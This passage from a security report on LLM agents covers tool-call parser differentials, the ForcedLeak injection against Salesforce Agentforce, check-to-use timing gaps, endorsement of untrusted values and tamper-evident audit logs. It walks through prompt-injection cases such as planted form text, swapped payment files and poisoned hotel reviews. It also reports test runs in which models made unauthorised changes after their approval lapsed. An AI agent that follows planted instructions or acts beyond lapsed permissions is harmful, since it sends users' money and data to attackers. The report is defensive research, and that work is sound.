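for every string that passes. Testing one of the programs alone cannot establish this.

Models usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format whose rules don't fully specify how to handle some cases, including repeated fields. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, gave identical input to 17 programs that read or validate JSON, and most pairs of programs handled some of it differently. In one test, a guard approved the cancellation of the user's flight reservation, but the tool cancelled another customer's. The audit log recorded only the call the guard approved.

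The attacker in that test could alter calls in transit. An attacker who can only write an email can do less, because none of the ten models tested reproduced the ambiguous structure in the call itself. The models did copy it into arguments that themselves contained JSON text.

Some obvious repairs, such as stricter validation, comparing two parsers, and checking the call once but forwarding the original text, failed against an attacker who knew about them. The repair that worked stopped all 7,412 crafted inputs. It parses each call once, including any JSON inside its arguments, keeps only the fields in the approved schema, and gives the resulting object to the tool. If the object crosses a network, the software also seals it together with the call's identifier.

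An endorser should likewise release the canonical form it checked and discard the string it received. If the account number in an email matches one in the ledger, the endorser can send the bank the ledger's copy, so no characters from the email reach the bank.

Shell commands have the same problem. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) studied eight coding agents. Each one checks a command and then passes the original text to a shell, which interprets it again. Li traced the resulting failures to 17 causes. In live trials, every agent produced a prohibited effect with both models tested. Li reported the newly found flaws to the vendors in November 2026 and withheld the details needed to reproduce them.

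Li's repair, ShellPlan, translates a command once into a plan, checks the plan and runs it without a shell. It also checks what each program would do with its arguments, for the same reason that CXI authorises exact effects. ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 attack cases. However, ten models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with it, compared with 93 without it. Most of the tasks that failed because of its refusals were attempted by the smaller models.

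The form of a tool call can also change a guard model's verdict. In *ToolRosetta* (2026), rewriting the same calls as code or shell commands shifted the results of four specialised guards by 21 to 47 percentage points. A forty-line parser that restored the original form also restored the original verdicts, but it works only for those particular rewritings, not for arbitrary code.

### When a trusted name changes hands

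An allowlist usually contains names, such as web domains. The person who added a name trusted whoever held it at the time, but the entry also covers anyone who acquires the name later.

In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found this weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business AI agents, and called the attack ForcedLeak. An outsider could put instructions into a sales enquiry form that an agent would later process. Salesforce had a browser rule limiting where pages could load images from, which should have kept the agent's output from contacting an attacker's server. But as Willison explains, the rule still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain and showed that customer data reached their server.

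According to The Hacker News (2025), Noma blamed weak context validation, an overly permissive model and the bypassed browser rule. Salesforce regained control of the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted URLs for its agents' output, the same article reports. According to Willison, Salesforce also corrected the old rule.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its own agent security platform, so the company has a commercial interest in such findings. But Salesforce's repairs support the central facts.

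ForcedLeak exposed private data, so the check that failed there controlled declassification in the strict sense. An endorser can fail the same way if its list is out of date. In Seip and colleagues' invoice tasks, a trusted file lists each vendor's email address. If a vendor lets its domain lapse, the next owner can send correctly signed mail from the listed address, and it will pass the comparison with the file.

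Salesforce's new list of trusted URLs will develop the same fault if nobody maintains it. Every entry needs an expiry date and someone responsible for renewing it. An entry is safer still if it records something that doesn't pass to the name's next owner, such as the vendor's public key or, for software, a digest of the approved version.

The sink then has to use the recorded version. Santos-Grueiro lists a flaw, since fixed, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. A user had approved a plug-in at one exact version, but the product ran the latest code from a branch with the same name.

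### When something changes after the check

A check can also go out of date within seconds. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent approved to mark invoice 4711 as paid. Before the agent does so, the company blocklists the vendor. The agent's request is still the same, but the approval should no longer count. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

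In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study changes between check and use in language-model agents. They examined 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two tool calls and judged that 56 could go wrong if something changed between one call and a later one. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage vulnerable plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53. Merging two tool calls into one operation shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

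With all the paper's defences combined, the share of vulnerable runs fell from 12% to 8%. The paper doesn't explain why the starting share was only 12% when 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable, so the gap measurements are easier to interpret than this drop.

Browser agents have longer gaps because the model may spend several seconds studying a page before it clicks. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. All ten failed a test in which the user wanted a ticket for at most $600 and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. Three coped when a button moved or an advertisement covered it, because they selected the button itself rather than a position on the screen.

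A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. The researchers then added a monitor to one agent. The monitor cancelled the click if the page had changed since the agent last viewed it. No attack succeeded in ten runs of each of the 14 cases, but a gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only two papers on this problem. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) collects 17 patched flaws from three agent products. In five of them, the product still applied an approval after something had changed, such as the script the user had approved. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered.

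He also tested whether models notice when their permission lapses. The system prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent began preparing the change, the test withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. These are the runs that ended with an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
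| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. The stronger models obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the tool that would have revealed the change. In some of the runs without a signal, the agent had no way to find out about the change. Those results are weak evidence about its judgement, but they do show that the check has to happen at the sink.

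### Binding an approval to a digest and a snapshot

The digest in the grant for the 480-euro payment reveals a change to the account number, but not to the supplier's record. If accounts blocks the supplier after the endorser has minted the grant, the digest still matches. The grant therefore also needs the record's version number, and the gateway should pay only if

digest(request) = digest in the grant, and
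current version of the supplier's record = version in the grant.

*Loop Engineering* (2026) uses a similar rule for human approvals of software changes. Each approval includes a hash of the exact version, and any new version invalidates it, even if the branch name stays the same. Systems need this version check as well as a check for cancellation. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), a dispatcher that checked only for cancellation passed every cancellation test but failed every test in which the target had changed.

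An endorser that relies on several records needs a snapshot, a consistent view of all of them at one moment. *Matoi* (2026) points out that records read separately can each be current when read and still contradict one another. The endorser might read the supplier's account number just before it is corrected and the supplier's "verified" status just after, and so treat the old number as verified.

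Santos-Grueiro gives a related example in which every claim is true. Applied to the invoice, it would go like this:

1. Approval 3 covers a payment based on version 7 of the supplier's record.
2. Accounts edits the record, which becomes version 8.
3. Someone gives approval 4 for version 8 and then withdraws it.
4. The gateway finds that approval 3 is still active and that approval 4 names the current version, so it pays.

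No active approval covers version 8. The gateway has to require that the permission and the version number come from the same approval.

The check and the payment must also happen in one atomic step, so that no other change can come between them. Otherwise the record could change just after the gateway compares the versions. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) converts the action to standard form again at this point and recalculates the grant's digest, so the final check doesn't depend on an earlier reading.

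One database can do all this in a transaction, but approvals and payments often belong to different services. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use grant from the approval service that expires quickly. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock may be wrong by up to ε seconds, the payment service can use it at most

τ + 2ε

seconds after it was issued. A 60-second reservation with clocks accurate to one second could therefore still work up to 62 seconds later, even if someone had withdrawn the approval in the meantime. And once the gateway has sent a payment to an outside bank, withdrawing the approval cannot call it back.

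### What a refusal tells an attacker

A validator that explains its refusals helps an attacker find a value that passes. Suppose a dishonest supplier listed in the ledger sends an invoice for 900 euros. The agent replies that the amount exceeds the 500-euro limit for automatic payment, so the supplier makes the next invoice for exactly 500 euros.

A bare "no" reveals less, but it still reveals something. If the limit is a whole number of euros up to 10,000, and the supplier can test amounts without completing a payment, he can halve the range with each attempt and find the limit in at most 14 attempts, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384 is more than 10,000. A refusal that gives one of m reasons reveals up to log₂ m bits, and these bits add up over repeated refusals, as they do over repeated narrow answers.

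The endorser should therefore return the same short refusal whatever the reason, and write the reason to a log that the agent cannot read. It should also limit the number of attempts per invoice and pass the case to a person when the limit is reached. Withholding the reason makes honest mistakes harder to correct, so the user may need to see it on a screen that the agent cannot read.

An agent can also leak what it infers from a refused call, which Chinaei calls causality laundering. Ordinary label tracking misses this leak because the refused call returns no data that could carry a label. ARM's link between a refused call and the next one is meant to stop the leak.

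He calls the link a counterfactual edge, because the next call might have been different without the refusal. ARM has no access to the model's reasoning, so it always treats the refusal as having influenced the next call.

He tested ARM on three scripted attacks, against a simpler version that checked only whether a value could be matched to earlier tool results. The two versions were otherwise the same:

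| Attack | Why the simpler version allowed it | What ARM used to block it |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal, the agent emails someone that a password file exists | The refused call returned no data | The link from the refusal to the email |
| A formatting tool rewrites a payment request from an email | The text matches the formatting tool's output | The path back to the original email |
| The agent writes to an address that an outsider put in a contact record | The address appears in the record | A separate label on the address field |

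ARM blocked all three attacks and the simpler version blocked none. Chinaei designed each attack so that blocking it required one particular feature of ARM. He describes the simpler version as deliberately minimal, so it does not represent FIDES or any other published system. The test used no live model. It shows that the three features work, but not how many real attacks ARM would stop.

Chinaei also concedes that ARM can miss longer chains, because it links a refusal only to the call that follows. An agent might pass what it learned from the refusal through several harmless-looking calls before sending it out. This assumes that the links stop at that next call, which his published algorithm doesn't ensure. An attacker could also have the agent try many files and report the pattern of refusals, which reveals more than any single refusal.

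ARM records refused tool calls. A developer could record refused endorsements in the same way, so that an account number proposed after five refusals would not look like a first attempt.

### When one endorsed value becomes the evidence for the next

So far, each failure affects one value. The damage spreads if the endorser adds an approved value to the trusted facts that it uses for later checks. With T for those facts and v for the new value, the next check uses

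T′ = T ∪ {v}

and if v is wrong, correct code will go on approving whatever agrees with it. On the invoice, this might happen as follows:

1. An intruder in the supplier's mailbox writes that the supplier has changed banks. The endorser confirms that the email came from the supplier's domain and enters the new account number in the ledger.
2. A week later, the intruder sends the 480-euro invoice with the same number. The endorser finds the number in the ledger and mints a grant, and the money goes to the intruder.
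3. The real supplier sends its next invoice with the old number. It no longer matches the ledger, so the agent treats the genuine invoice as suspicious.

The mistake was in step 1, where the endorser checked who had sent the email but recorded the number as if it had checked who owned the account. The lookup in step 2 worked correctly. Because the number is now in the ledger, the intruder doesn't have to get past the endorser again for each invoice. A year of monthly invoices at 480 euros would send him 5,760 euros unless someone noticed.

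ARM could catch this within one session if its graph recorded both the ledger update and the later lookup, because the payment would then inherit the email's low trust. But the graph covers only one session, so a new session a week later would read the account number as ordinary trusted output from the ledger. Garby and colleagues' tag, which stops a program from endorsing the same value twice, would also have to be stored with the number to carry over to the new session.

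The ledger should therefore record which check admitted each account number. A number from an authenticated email could be good enough to flag a discrepancy, but not to release a payment until the accounts team has phoned the supplier. The endorser should also separate approval for a payment from approval to change the ledger, as the macaroon's "action" caveat does.

Some changes to trusted records happen as side effects that nobody requested. Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, collects the lasting changes an operation makes and compares them with the approved ones before later steps can rely on the result. In their example, updating invoice 4711 sets off an automatic rule in the database that adds a notification nobody approved. EffectMatch undoes both changes and stops the dependent tasks. On twelve business tasks with faults added, it rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations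 of task and fault.

EffectMatch could catch a rule that copied an account number from a paid invoice into the supplier's record. It would not stop the intruder in step 1, because the endorser had approved that exact change to the ledger.

When the accounts department finds the wrong number, correcting the ledger protects only future payments. The company also has to find the earlier payments that relied on the wrong number, which is much easier if each grant includes the version of the supplier's record that the endorser used.

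## What an auditor needs to see

A company that finds a payment to the intruder's account must find out what went wrong and which other payments are affected. An auditor can examine the endorser's code, the decisions it made, and the later actions that relied on those decisions. Each needs its own audit, because correct code can still use a wrong ledger, and a full record of one approval doesn't show which later payments depended on it.

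### Endorsements a reviewer can list

A code auditor first needs a list of every place where trust can rise, which she can compile only if each endorsement is an explicit operation. In an LLMbda program, she can search for the word `endorse`. FIDES is harder to audit because it relaxes its rules for values of small types. Garby and colleagues point out that when one of these values passes a policy, nobody can tell from that run whether it was the relaxation the designers intended or a real leak.

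The list is also easier to review if developers write it in advance. Randori's planner writes new endorsements for every task, so a reviewer can usually read them only afterwards, and only if the software saved the plan. A developer could instead give the planner a fixed set of reviewed endorsers and reject any plan that uses the raw operation.

Each endorser then needs a specification. In CXI, where endorsers issue typed releases, Santos-Grueiro has each specification declare six things. For the supplier's account number they might be:

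| Part | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Input scope | An account number extracted from an authenticated supplier email |
| Output type | The IBAN of a supplier in the ledger |
| Destination | The account field of an invoice payment |
| Canonical form | Capital letters and digits, no spaces |
| Validator | Equal to the account in the current record of the supplier the user named |
| Negative tests | Inputs that the endorser must refuse |

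The negative tests show whether the other lines hold in practice. The endorser should refuse the intruder's IBAN even with correct check digits. It should also refuse another supplier's genuine account, and the right account if the agent tries to use it to edit the ledger. A test that only changes one digit would pass even if the validator checked nothing but the IBAN checksum.

Santos-Grueiro also tests for ways around the gate. For the invoice, a tester could use the agent's credentials to call the bank without a grant and confirm that the call fails.

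The review applies only to the version the reviewer read, so the company should compare a digest of the running code with a digest of the reviewed code. Similarly, Chinaei's ARM stores a digest of each tool's input format at the first call and refuses later calls if the format has changed.

### The precedent in web browsers

Web developers have tried this kind of audit on a large scale. In DOM-based cross-site scripting (DOM XSS), a web page passes attacker-controlled text to a browser function that runs it as code. For example, a search page might read the search term from its own URL and insert it into the page as HTML. An attacker can then send people a link whose search term contains a program, which runs with the site's access to their data.

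Trusted Types, a browser feature, makes those functions reject ordinary text and accept only special objects. The site's code can create these objects only through a named function called a policy, which typically removes anything dangerous from the text first. In this report's terms, the policy is an endorser and the browser function is a sink. According to MDN's *Trusted Types API* reference page, the feature has worked in the latest version of every major browser since February 2026.

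Kotowicz (2021) reports on Google's use of Trusted Types. With the feature, a reviewer could concentrate on a single function instead of considering the whole application and more than 60 dangerous functions. Google had moved 130 services to Trusted Types and observed no DOM XSS in them. Kotowicz also examined earlier DOM XSS bugs that Google's code analysis had missed, and estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of them.

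Many of the remaining bugs were in the functions that clean HTML, and a function with such a bug is equivalent to a faulty validator. The browser can ensure that text passes through a policy, but it can't check whether the policy makes the text safe, so it would accept a policy that returned its input unchanged.

Google allowed some risky old code to create trusted objects without proper checks. It labelled these exceptions "legacy conversions" and tracked them separately, so the owners of each application knew about the remaining risk.

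Another gap concerned who could create a policy. A site can publish a list of permitted policy names, and the browser then refuses to create any other, according to MDN's *Content-Security-Policy*. Google had not turned this restriction on for its own services in 2021 and relied on code analysis to catch any unsafe policy that a new software library might add. An agent needs a similar list of permitted endorsers, or a plug-in could add its own endorser.

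The migration also removed many places where a policy might have been needed. In Visual Studio Code, a program of nearly a million lines, a tool found 108 uses that Trusted Types would block, and developers could easily fix 75% of them without writing a policy. An agent can similarly avoid endorsing an account number from an email by fetching the number from the ledger instead.

### How much review this takes

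Google had earlier enforced similar rules when developers compiled their code. In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern describe a central list of exceptions that only security reviewers could extend. The reviewer first checked that the developer could not use one of the safe functions, then checked whether the code was secure. The system also included functions that could mark any text as safe, but Google banned these by default, so every use needed a review.

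Between October 2018 and February 2019, the reviewers received fewer than eight requests a week on average, while developers submitted around 10,000 JavaScript changes a week. In one product, reported DOM XSS bugs fell from ten in the year before adoption to two during adoption and one in the year after. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. Across the company, a growing share of the remaining bugs came from old code that did not use the safe functions, which is consistent with the rules having helped.

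*Secure by Design* (Dworken and Weichselbaum, 2025) reports that hundreds of Google applications together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. It lists Trusted Types as one of 21 protections for these applications, so the low rate can't be attributed to Trusted Types alone.

This is good evidence that a large organisation can send risky values through a few reviewed functions without overwhelming the reviewers. It is weaker evidence that an agent's endorsers will be correct. A function that cleans HTML can work from the text alone because the dangerous parts are in the text, but an endorser can't tell who owns an account from its number alone.

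### What a proof leaves for the auditor

A machine-checked proof can replace part of the code review. LLMbda's proofs, for example, cover how labels pass through every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run.

Garby and colleagues describe two leaks in CaMeL that show how easily such a check can go wrong. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns it a new value. If a secret causes the program to skip the assignment, the old value keeps its public label, although it now reveals something about the secret. A program could use this to send an email only when the user's bank balance exceeds a certain amount.

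The other leak involves an ordinary Python loop, outside CaMeL's tracking, that restarts a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt reveals up to one bit of it. One bit may not matter, but an attacker who can make the loop repeat can extract the whole secret. A proof about the interpreter alone would not have ruled this out.

The auditor still has to examine everything around the proven part, such as the loop that restarts the agent, the tools, and the labels on incoming data. A proof about labels also does not show that the validator checks for the right thing or that the ledger is correct.

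### The record of one decision

To judge a single endorsement, an auditor needs to know what the endorser checked and which rules it applied. The record for the 480-euro invoice might look like this, with the account number stored as the same keyed digest as in the grant:

| Field | Entry | Role in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number | 512 | None |
| Time | 14:45 | Input |
| Value | HMAC(D, "DE89370400440532013000") | Input |
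| Sources | Digests of the email and the quarantined model's answer | None |
| Old label | Untrusted | None |
| New label | Trusted for the destination below | Result |
| Endorser | Ledger match, version 3, with a digest of its code | Input |
| Policy | Version 12 | Input |
| Trusted state | The user's request; the supplier's record, version 7 | Input |
| Destination | Account field of the payment gateway, for 480.00 EUR | Input |
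| Expiry | 15:00 | Result |
| Outcome | Accepted, grant 81c4 | Result |

To replay the decision, the auditor runs version 3 of the endorser with version 12 of the policy on the recorded inputs and checks that she gets the same results. The company must have kept those versions and version 7 of the supplier's record, because she can't replay the decision from version numbers alone.

The digest is enough here because the endorser only tests whether two account numbers are equal. An auditor with the key D can compute the digest of the account in version 7 and compare it with the recorded one. For a different check, such as whether a date falls within a range, the auditor would need the value itself, which the company could keep encrypted in a separate store.

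An auditor can replay a check exactly only if the record includes every input the endorser used. If the endorser consulted a website, the record must include what the website returned. If a model supplied part of the expectation, as in SA-CUA, the record must include the model's output, because the model may produce a different one next time. LLMbda's interpreter always gives the same result once the model's outputs are fixed, so an auditor with the saved outputs could rerun a whole plan.

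If the replay gives a different result, either the record is wrong or it omits something that influenced the decision. If the replay gives the same result but the money went to the wrong account, the rule or the trusted facts were wrong. The replay doesn't use the sources or the old label, but the auditor needs them to trace how the number reached the endorser.

ARM's log has less detail. Chinaei says it records the tool's name and arguments, the decision, the reason and the result of each layer of checks. An auditor could see from these why ARM blocked a call, but would also need the policy version and the session's graph to reproduce the decision. Logging the arguments in full would put account numbers in the log.

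### A log that reveals edits

Someone who has arranged a false payment may also try to change the record of it. ARM makes this harder with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digest of the one before. If H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, the log stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

next to each record. For the first three records, this gives

h₁ = H(h₀, record₁)
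h₂ = H(h₁, record₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, record₃)

Suppose an intruder changes record 2 so that it names a different version of the supplier's record. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a value for h₂ that doesn't match the stored one. If the intruder replaces h₂ as well, the mismatch moves to h₃, because h₃ depends on h₂. To hide the change, he has to replace every later hash up to and including the last one, called the head.

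*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) uses a similar chain to protect an agent's stored context. Each hash also covers the signature on the request that caused the change, which ties the change to whoever signed the request.

The claim that the chain verifies if and only if nobody has tampered with it is true only if the verifier already knows the correct head. If someone deletes everything after record 2, the remaining records still form a valid chain that ends at h₂. Someone who controls the computer that writes the log can also change record 2 and recompute every later hash, because SHA-256 needs no secret key. Signatures would not prevent this if the signing key is on the same computer.

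The computer therefore has to send the head regularly to a place it can't alter, such as a server run by the company's outside auditor. If it sends h₃ and an intruder later rewrites record 2, his new chain will not lead to the published h₃. If he cuts the log off after record 2, the auditor will notice that h₃ is missing. If the computer publishes one head every minute, an intruder can still rewrite up to a minute of records that no published head covers yet.

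A published head shows that a record hasn't changed since publication, but the record may have been false from the start. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that a compromised host can lie about where data came from, and Chinaei assumes that an attacker cannot modify ARM. An intruder who controls the endorser could write a false record or make a payment without recording it. The auditor should therefore compare the log with the bank statement, which comes from outside the host, and check that every payment the agent made corresponds to a recorded decision.

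### Finding everything that relied on a wrong endorsement

ARM follows the links in its graph backwards, from a call to its sources. An investigator who has found a wrong endorsement follows them forwards. For an endorsement e, the actions to examine are

affected(e) = { a : a path leads from e to action a }

Suppose the intruder's change-of-bank email arrives after the genuine payment in decision 512. Decision 530 accepts his account number, and the ledger stores it as version 8 of the supplier's record. The links might then look like this:

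```
decision 530 -> record version 8
version 8 -> decision 547 -> 480 euros paid to the intruder
version 8 -> decision 551 -> supplier's genuine invoice refused
version 8 -> version 9 -> decision 563 -> another 480 euros paid
```

Version 9 corrects only the supplier's postal address and still contains the wrong account number. A search for decisions that used version 8 would miss the second payment. The auditor also needs to see the refusal in decision 551, because the company still owes the supplier that money. ARM includes refused calls in its graph, so searching the graph could find them.

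These events may be weeks apart, in sessions that ARM's graph doesn't connect. The decision records can connect them if each ledger version also names the decision that created it.

The search may return items the value didn't affect, because a link shows only that one thing could have influenced another. If an agent had the wrong account number in its context while it wrote ten unrelated emails, all ten may appear in the results. The search can also miss affected items if a model retyped the number and the software recorded no link. Searching the records for the digest of the intruder's account number would find such cases, provided the endorser put the number in standard form before computing the digest.

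### What revocation can stop

Once the company knows that decision 530 was wrong, it should first cancel any unspent grants that depend on it. An expiry caveat limits how long a forgotten grant can do harm. The company should then restore the right account number and make the endorser stop accepting the wrong one. It should also end any agent session that has read the wrong number, because changing a label doesn't remove text from a model's context.

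The revocation should go in a new log entry that refers to decision 530, because deleting or correcting the old entry would break the chain and remove the evidence of what the agent relied on.

None of this brings back money that has left the company. The company can ask the bank to recall a payment, but the bank may refuse, or the intruder may already have withdrawn the money. If the agent has emailed the wrong account number to a colleague, it can send a correction, but the colleague may already have used the number.

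A spent grant doesn't prove that the bank made the payment, so the investigator has to check the bank's records before asking for money back or paying the supplier again.

Revoking a grant works only before the effect leaves the company's systems, so a delay can be useful. If the gateway held the first payment to any new account for two days, the accounts department would have those two days to phone the supplier and, if necessary, cancel the grant.

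## Where the approaches disagree and what the evidence shows

A two-day hold on payments to new accounts also delays every legitimate first payment. How disruptive this is depends on how often an agent needs a value that no trusted record contains. Researchers disagree about whether simple checks can handle enough real tasks, who should be allowed to endorse a value, and how to interpret the published security scores.

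### Whether a check needs a model's judgment

Both Santos-Grueiro and Seip et al. leave the final check to ordinary code, because a reviewer can predict its behavior and an attacker can't sway it with persuasive wording. But people often give an agent a document because they don't know the details in it, and then the code may have no trusted record to compare it with.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) has a model read the document instead. In one worked example, the user asks the agent to pay the electricity bill described in `bills.txt`. The model finds that the file only describes a bill and contains nothing addressed to the AI. It allows the payment because the proposed account number and amount match the file and the user asked for a payment based on it.

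A list of known payees would refuse this payment if the electricity company were new. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested such a list on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. The list blocked attackers' accounts, but it also blocked one legitimate first payment, which alone reduced the share of tasks completed when no attacker was present from 100% to 80% for both models. One model had resisted every attack without the list, so the list was a net loss for that model. Because a single payment caused the drop, the test shows that wrong refusals happen, but not how common they would be in real use.

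### When a file dictates the payment

In another AgentDojo task, the agent must pay a bill stored in a text file. The attacker can replace the file's contents with his own payment request. Both successful attacks on Randori, the banking agent whose planner writes its own endorsements, were of this kind.

The genuine request and the attacker's have the same form. Let a be the supplier's account number and b the attacker's. Both come from the same file, so they have the same label ℓ, and both are IBANs. A check that uses only the label and the type must therefore treat them alike:

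V(ℓ, IBAN) = accept ⟹ both a and b pass
V(ℓ, IBAN) = refuse ⟹ neither passes

More detailed records of where the value came from would help only if they showed who had written that part of the file. Garby and colleagues point out that a defence based on information flow can stop this attack only by refusing every payment that depends on the file.

A model that reads the file has more information, but this helps only if the attacker writes something suspicious. Suppose the attacker copies the electricity bill from Agent-Sentry's example and changes only the IBAN. The file is still a plain description, the payment still matches it, and the user still asked for the payment, so the model has no reason to change its answer.

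The same bill could also get past a prompt-injection classifier. Costa and colleagues mention such classifiers as a possible way to upgrade a document's label, but warn against relying too heavily on them. Even for attacks that do contain planted instructions, *AutoDojo* (2026) adds versions adapted to the defence, because a filter can stop every standard attack just by recognising how it is written.

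A model's judgment adds little protection for account numbers against a careful attacker. It is more useful for choices where a mistake does little harm, such as how to categorize an email.

It is unclear how many tasks this leaves out. Garby and colleagues identify three of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks as impossible without endorsement, but the benchmark's designers chose the 16 tasks, so they are not a sample of what people ask agents to do. A company could get a better figure by counting how many of last year's invoices named an account that was already in its ledger when the invoice arrived. For package names, addresses and other values, researchers would need logs of real agent use. They could check whether a source trusted beforehand could have confirmed each untrusted value that reached a consequential action. For the values no source could confirm, they could test whether a model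 can tell the genuine documents from copies with a substituted value.

### A hotel review that counts as an attack

AgentDojo also counts some attacks as successful when they do no harm of this kind. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes one in its tests of TACIT, a system that runs an agent's code only if it passes a strict type checker. The user asked the agent to book one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel and then quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo's scoring code counted this as a successful attack because the answer contained the other hotel's name.

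The agent had not endorsed anything, and its policy allowed it to show public reviews to the user. The recommendation might still mislead her, but a label marking the text as untrusted could warn her. The case would be different if a false rating had caused the agent to make a booking.

Four systems have met one or both of these cases:

| System | Payment request in a replaced file | Recommendation in hotel reviews |
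|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | One success, which its designers place outside their threat model | One success by AgentDojo's count |
| Randori | Two successes in three runs with GPT-5.2, none with two other models | Banking tests only |
| TACIT | No successes | One success by AgentDojo's count |
| FIDES | No successes with policy checks on | Its researchers exclude such cases from their count |

Garby and colleagues argue that four independent systems have the same remaining failures, and that this is evidence of a limit on what information-flow defences can do. The file case shows such a limit, but the hotel case shows a fault in the scoring. Only CaMeL's results include both cases. FIDES's clean result doesn't show that its policy rules out the file attack, because the policy doesn't check the recipient's label.

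### Who should hold the power to endorse

The file attack works because the user gave the agent a task without saying which account she expected. The developer, the planner, the user or the owner of the data could have made the decision about that account. The emailed invoice contains the supplier's bank details, so the supplier is the owner in that case.

| Who endorses | What they know | What happens when they err |
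|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which sources and values suit each field | The same mistake affects every task until someone corrects the validator |
| Planner | What the user asked for | One task goes wrong, and the next plan may repeat the mistake |
| User | Whether she expected the payment or a change of bank | The payment goes wrong, or several do if she endorsed a whole document |
| Supplier | Its own account number | Every customer who relies on its statement may pay the wrong account |

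When the developer writes the validator, other people can review and test it before any attacker's text arrives. But the developer doesn't know what the user's task will be, so a strict validator may refuse a payment the user wants, as the known-payee list did.

A planner can adapt to the request. The paper on TypeGuard, which checks an agent's programs against security policies, suggests asking the user about tasks that no secure policy would allow. Garby and colleagues reply that an endorsement in the plan is a programmable form of the same remedy. An endorsement avoids interrupting the user, but it isn't equivalent to asking her, because the planner knows only what she typed.

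The user knows more, but Zheng and Yang note that a person can approve a misleading request, just as a trusted tool can return false data.

The supplier knows its own account number best and could sign it, but the signature would only show that the supplier, or someone with its key, vouches for the number. Even a signed invoice wouldn't establish that the customer owes 480 euros, because a dishonest supplier could sign a false one. The customer's side therefore has to decide whether to act on the supplier's evidence.

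These powers can be divided among the developer, who fixes which sources count as evidence, the planner, which chooses among the approved checks, and a person, who decides when no approved check applies. The main disagreement is about how often that person should have to step in. Seip and colleagues want the user's help only in specifying the task, while Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, also asks for it during the task.

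An experiment with office staff could help settle this. Over several weeks, one group would review every payment, and another would review only the payments that a ledger check could not confirm. The researchers would substitute a few account numbers in each group and count how many the staff let through. They would also need to count the wrong payments that the ledger check approved without asking anyone. If the second group caught a larger share of the substitutions it saw, that would support asking staff less often. The substitutions would have to be rare, because people who expect an attack in every tenth invoice would read more carefully than usual.

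### What near-perfect scores show

Several systems stop all or nearly all of the attacks in their tests. *Language-Based Agent Control* treats its perfect resistance rate as a consequence of enforcement, with no statistical uncertainty, because code enforces the policies and gives the same answer every time. This is reasonable for attacks that the policy forbids, but both attacks that succeeded against Randori did so while its enforcement was working correctly.

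The composition of the test also matters. AgentDojo's banking suite combines 16 user tasks with nine attacks, which makes 144 pairs. Garby and colleagues divide them according to what the attack needs:

- In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that would not appear in the plan for the user's task. If the user wants a summary of recent transactions, for example, the plan contains no payment for the attacker to redirect. Writing the plan before reading untrusted data is generally enough to stop such an attack.
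- In the other 47 pairs, the plan contains steps that the attack could use, so the labels and policy checks may have to stop it.

About two-thirds of a perfect score on this suite therefore comes from planning before exposure. Even the 47 pairs are a weak test of enforcement. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL without its policy checks, it still resisted 279 of 282 attacks on those pairs, so a system that resists all 282 does only slightly better than one with no policy checks.

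The same problem affects other tests. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, the standard Slack attacks all failed against both CaMeL and TypeGuard, even without policies, so the simulation that replaced the model's whole prompt is better evidence about enforcement. TACIT's custom test checked whether planted text could make an agent reveal secrets. Without the type system's protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed nothing in 120 trials, and MiniMax M2.5 resisted 97.5% of the attacks.

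Some agents also avoid an attack by failing to start the task. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) ran three banking tasks twice each with planted text. In two of the six runs, the agent called no tools and never received the text. In the other four, it sent money to the attacker. The resistance rate is 33% across all six runs, but zero across the four in which the agent received the text. Adding a scanner for planted text didn't change these numbers.

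### Why the scores cannot be ranked

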